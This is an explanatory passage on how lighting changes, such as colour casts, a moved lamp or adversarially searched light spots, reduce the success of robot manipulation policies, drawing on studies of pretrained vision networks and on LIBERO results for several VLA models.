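If the task depends on colour, a colour change can cause failures even when it preserves the edges. Under a light with half the usual green and blue, a white block that normally gives signals of 0.8 in the red, green and blue channels gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the same as a pink block under white light. A robot told to pick up the pink block may take the white one, even though it locates both perfectly. White balance can correct this, but strong hue jitter can't, because it teaches a policy to ignore colour.

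Moving a lamp matters much less when most of the light comes from all sides. If the ambient light in the cube example rises to 0.8 and the lamp's light falls to 0.25, the open table is as bright as before. Moving the lamp then darkens the right side of the cube by only 16% instead of 75%, and the new shadow is 20% darker than the open table instead of 80%. Changing the light's direction may therefore have almost no effect on test results in a room with large ceiling panels, while a single desk lamp in the same place causes many failures.

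### Image networks that separate objects from shadows

The cube example assumes a detector that cannot distinguish an object from its shadow. An image network that outlines objects correctly would avoid this error, so the accuracy of its outlines might predict how well a policy performs under new lighting.

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 15 pretrained image networks. They kept each network fixed and trained a small policy on its output, using ten demonstrations for each of ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail. They then changed the lighting, the textures or the number of distracting objects.

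Ten of the networks were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how much attention each patch receives. The researchers compared these attention maps with hand-drawn object outlines in ordinary photographs, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the area the network highlights and $B$ is the true area of the object. A perfect match gives 1. If the cube in the example is viewed from above, a detector that merged it with its shadow would score 25/43.75, or about 0.57.

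Among the vision transformers, a higher Jaccard index was associated with higher success in the changed scenes. Neither accuracy at classifying photographs nor a preference for shape over texture predicted success. Training on videos of people handling objects did not guarantee robustness. The best network designed for manipulation ranked seventh of the 15, and the success rate of one trained on such videos fell from about 40% in the original scenes to 7% in the changed ones.

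The link to segmentation is plausible but may have another cause. The vision transformers DINO and MoCo-v3, which both did well in changed scenes, trained on images with strong colour jitter, blur and other distortions. MVP, the weaker network in the real-robot test below, trained without them. Burns and colleagues conclude that these distortions matter more than whether the training used labels. The distortions can't be the whole explanation, since DINOv2 also trained with them, and on far more images, but did worse than the original DINO. The correlation also averages over lighting, textures and distractors, so it doesn't show whether good segmentation protects against a moved lamp.

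The real-robot test did change the light's direction. A two-armed robot learned from 50 demonstrations to pick up a screwdriver, then attempted the task under the new lighting with the screwdriver in new positions. The policy that started from MoCo-v3, which segments well, succeeded in four of ten attempts, and the one that started from MVP in none. Chance could explain this difference (p ≈ 0.09), and the new positions may have caused some of the failures. The kinds of failure are more informative than the success counts, because the MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo-v3 policy located it reliably but often chose a poor grasp point.

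In later results, Yang, Wu and colleagues also link success to stable image features, but they don't measure segmentation. The plain diffusion policy's keypoints moved least on the Goal suite, where it succeeded most often under new lighting, and most on Spatial, where it succeeded least often. CARROT's three suites don't follow this order. A more direct test of the explanation would be to have an image network outline a cube and its shadow separately, and then move the lamp during a grasp.

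### The worst spot of light and a random one

How much a location-dependent change hurts also depends on where it falls. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched for the spots of light that most disrupt a VLA on LIBERO. They define a spot by its centre $(x,y)$, radius $\sigma$ and intensity $I$, and its brightness at a point $z$ is

$$L(z) = I\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(x,y)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

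The search draws ten spots at random, runs the policy under each, and shifts the distribution it draws from towards the most harmful ones. It repeats this 50 times. A spot scores higher the more it changes the robot's movements, and gets a large bonus if the task fails, because a robot can move differently and still succeed. Limits on the settings rule out spots that overexpose or blacken the image.

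These are the average success rates over the four LIBERO suites:

| Model | Normal light | Random spot | Most harmful spots found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 62.0% | 37.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 74.0% | 52.0% |
| UniVLA | 92.7% | 87.5% | 65.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 95.0% | 88.0% |

For π0.5, a random spot made no clear difference, and even the searched spots lowered the success rate by only 8 points. For OpenVLA-OFT, random spots lowered it by 21 points, and searched spots by twice as much. These figures are averages, and the drops differed widely between suites. UniVLA lost only 1 point to the searched spots on Spatial, where it succeeded in 88% of attempts, but 40 points on Long, where it succeeded in 50%.

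The search changes position, size and intensity together, so some of the extra harm may come from brighter or larger spots rather than worse positions. Liu, Ruan and colleagues describe the spot as a lamp that casts shadows, but their formula includes neither shadows nor surface angles. The experiment therefore tests uneven brightness more than the direction of the light. It also does not compare the spot with an equally strong change across the whole image.

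Averaging a robot's results over random lights estimates how often it will fail as its surroundings vary, and the high LIBERO-Plus scores of current models are closer to this kind of result. Searching for a light that makes the robot fail tests whether one exists. This matters for a robot in a fixed workstation, where a badly placed lamp could make it fail all day.

Further training can reduce at least some of these weaknesses. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues trained π0.5 further on the harmful scenes they had found, its failure rate under spots chosen by search fell from 12.3% to 6.3%, while its failure rate in normal scenes rose from 4% to 5%. The tests before and after this training used the same type of spot, so the result doesn't show whether the training would also help when a real lamp moves and the shadows move with it.
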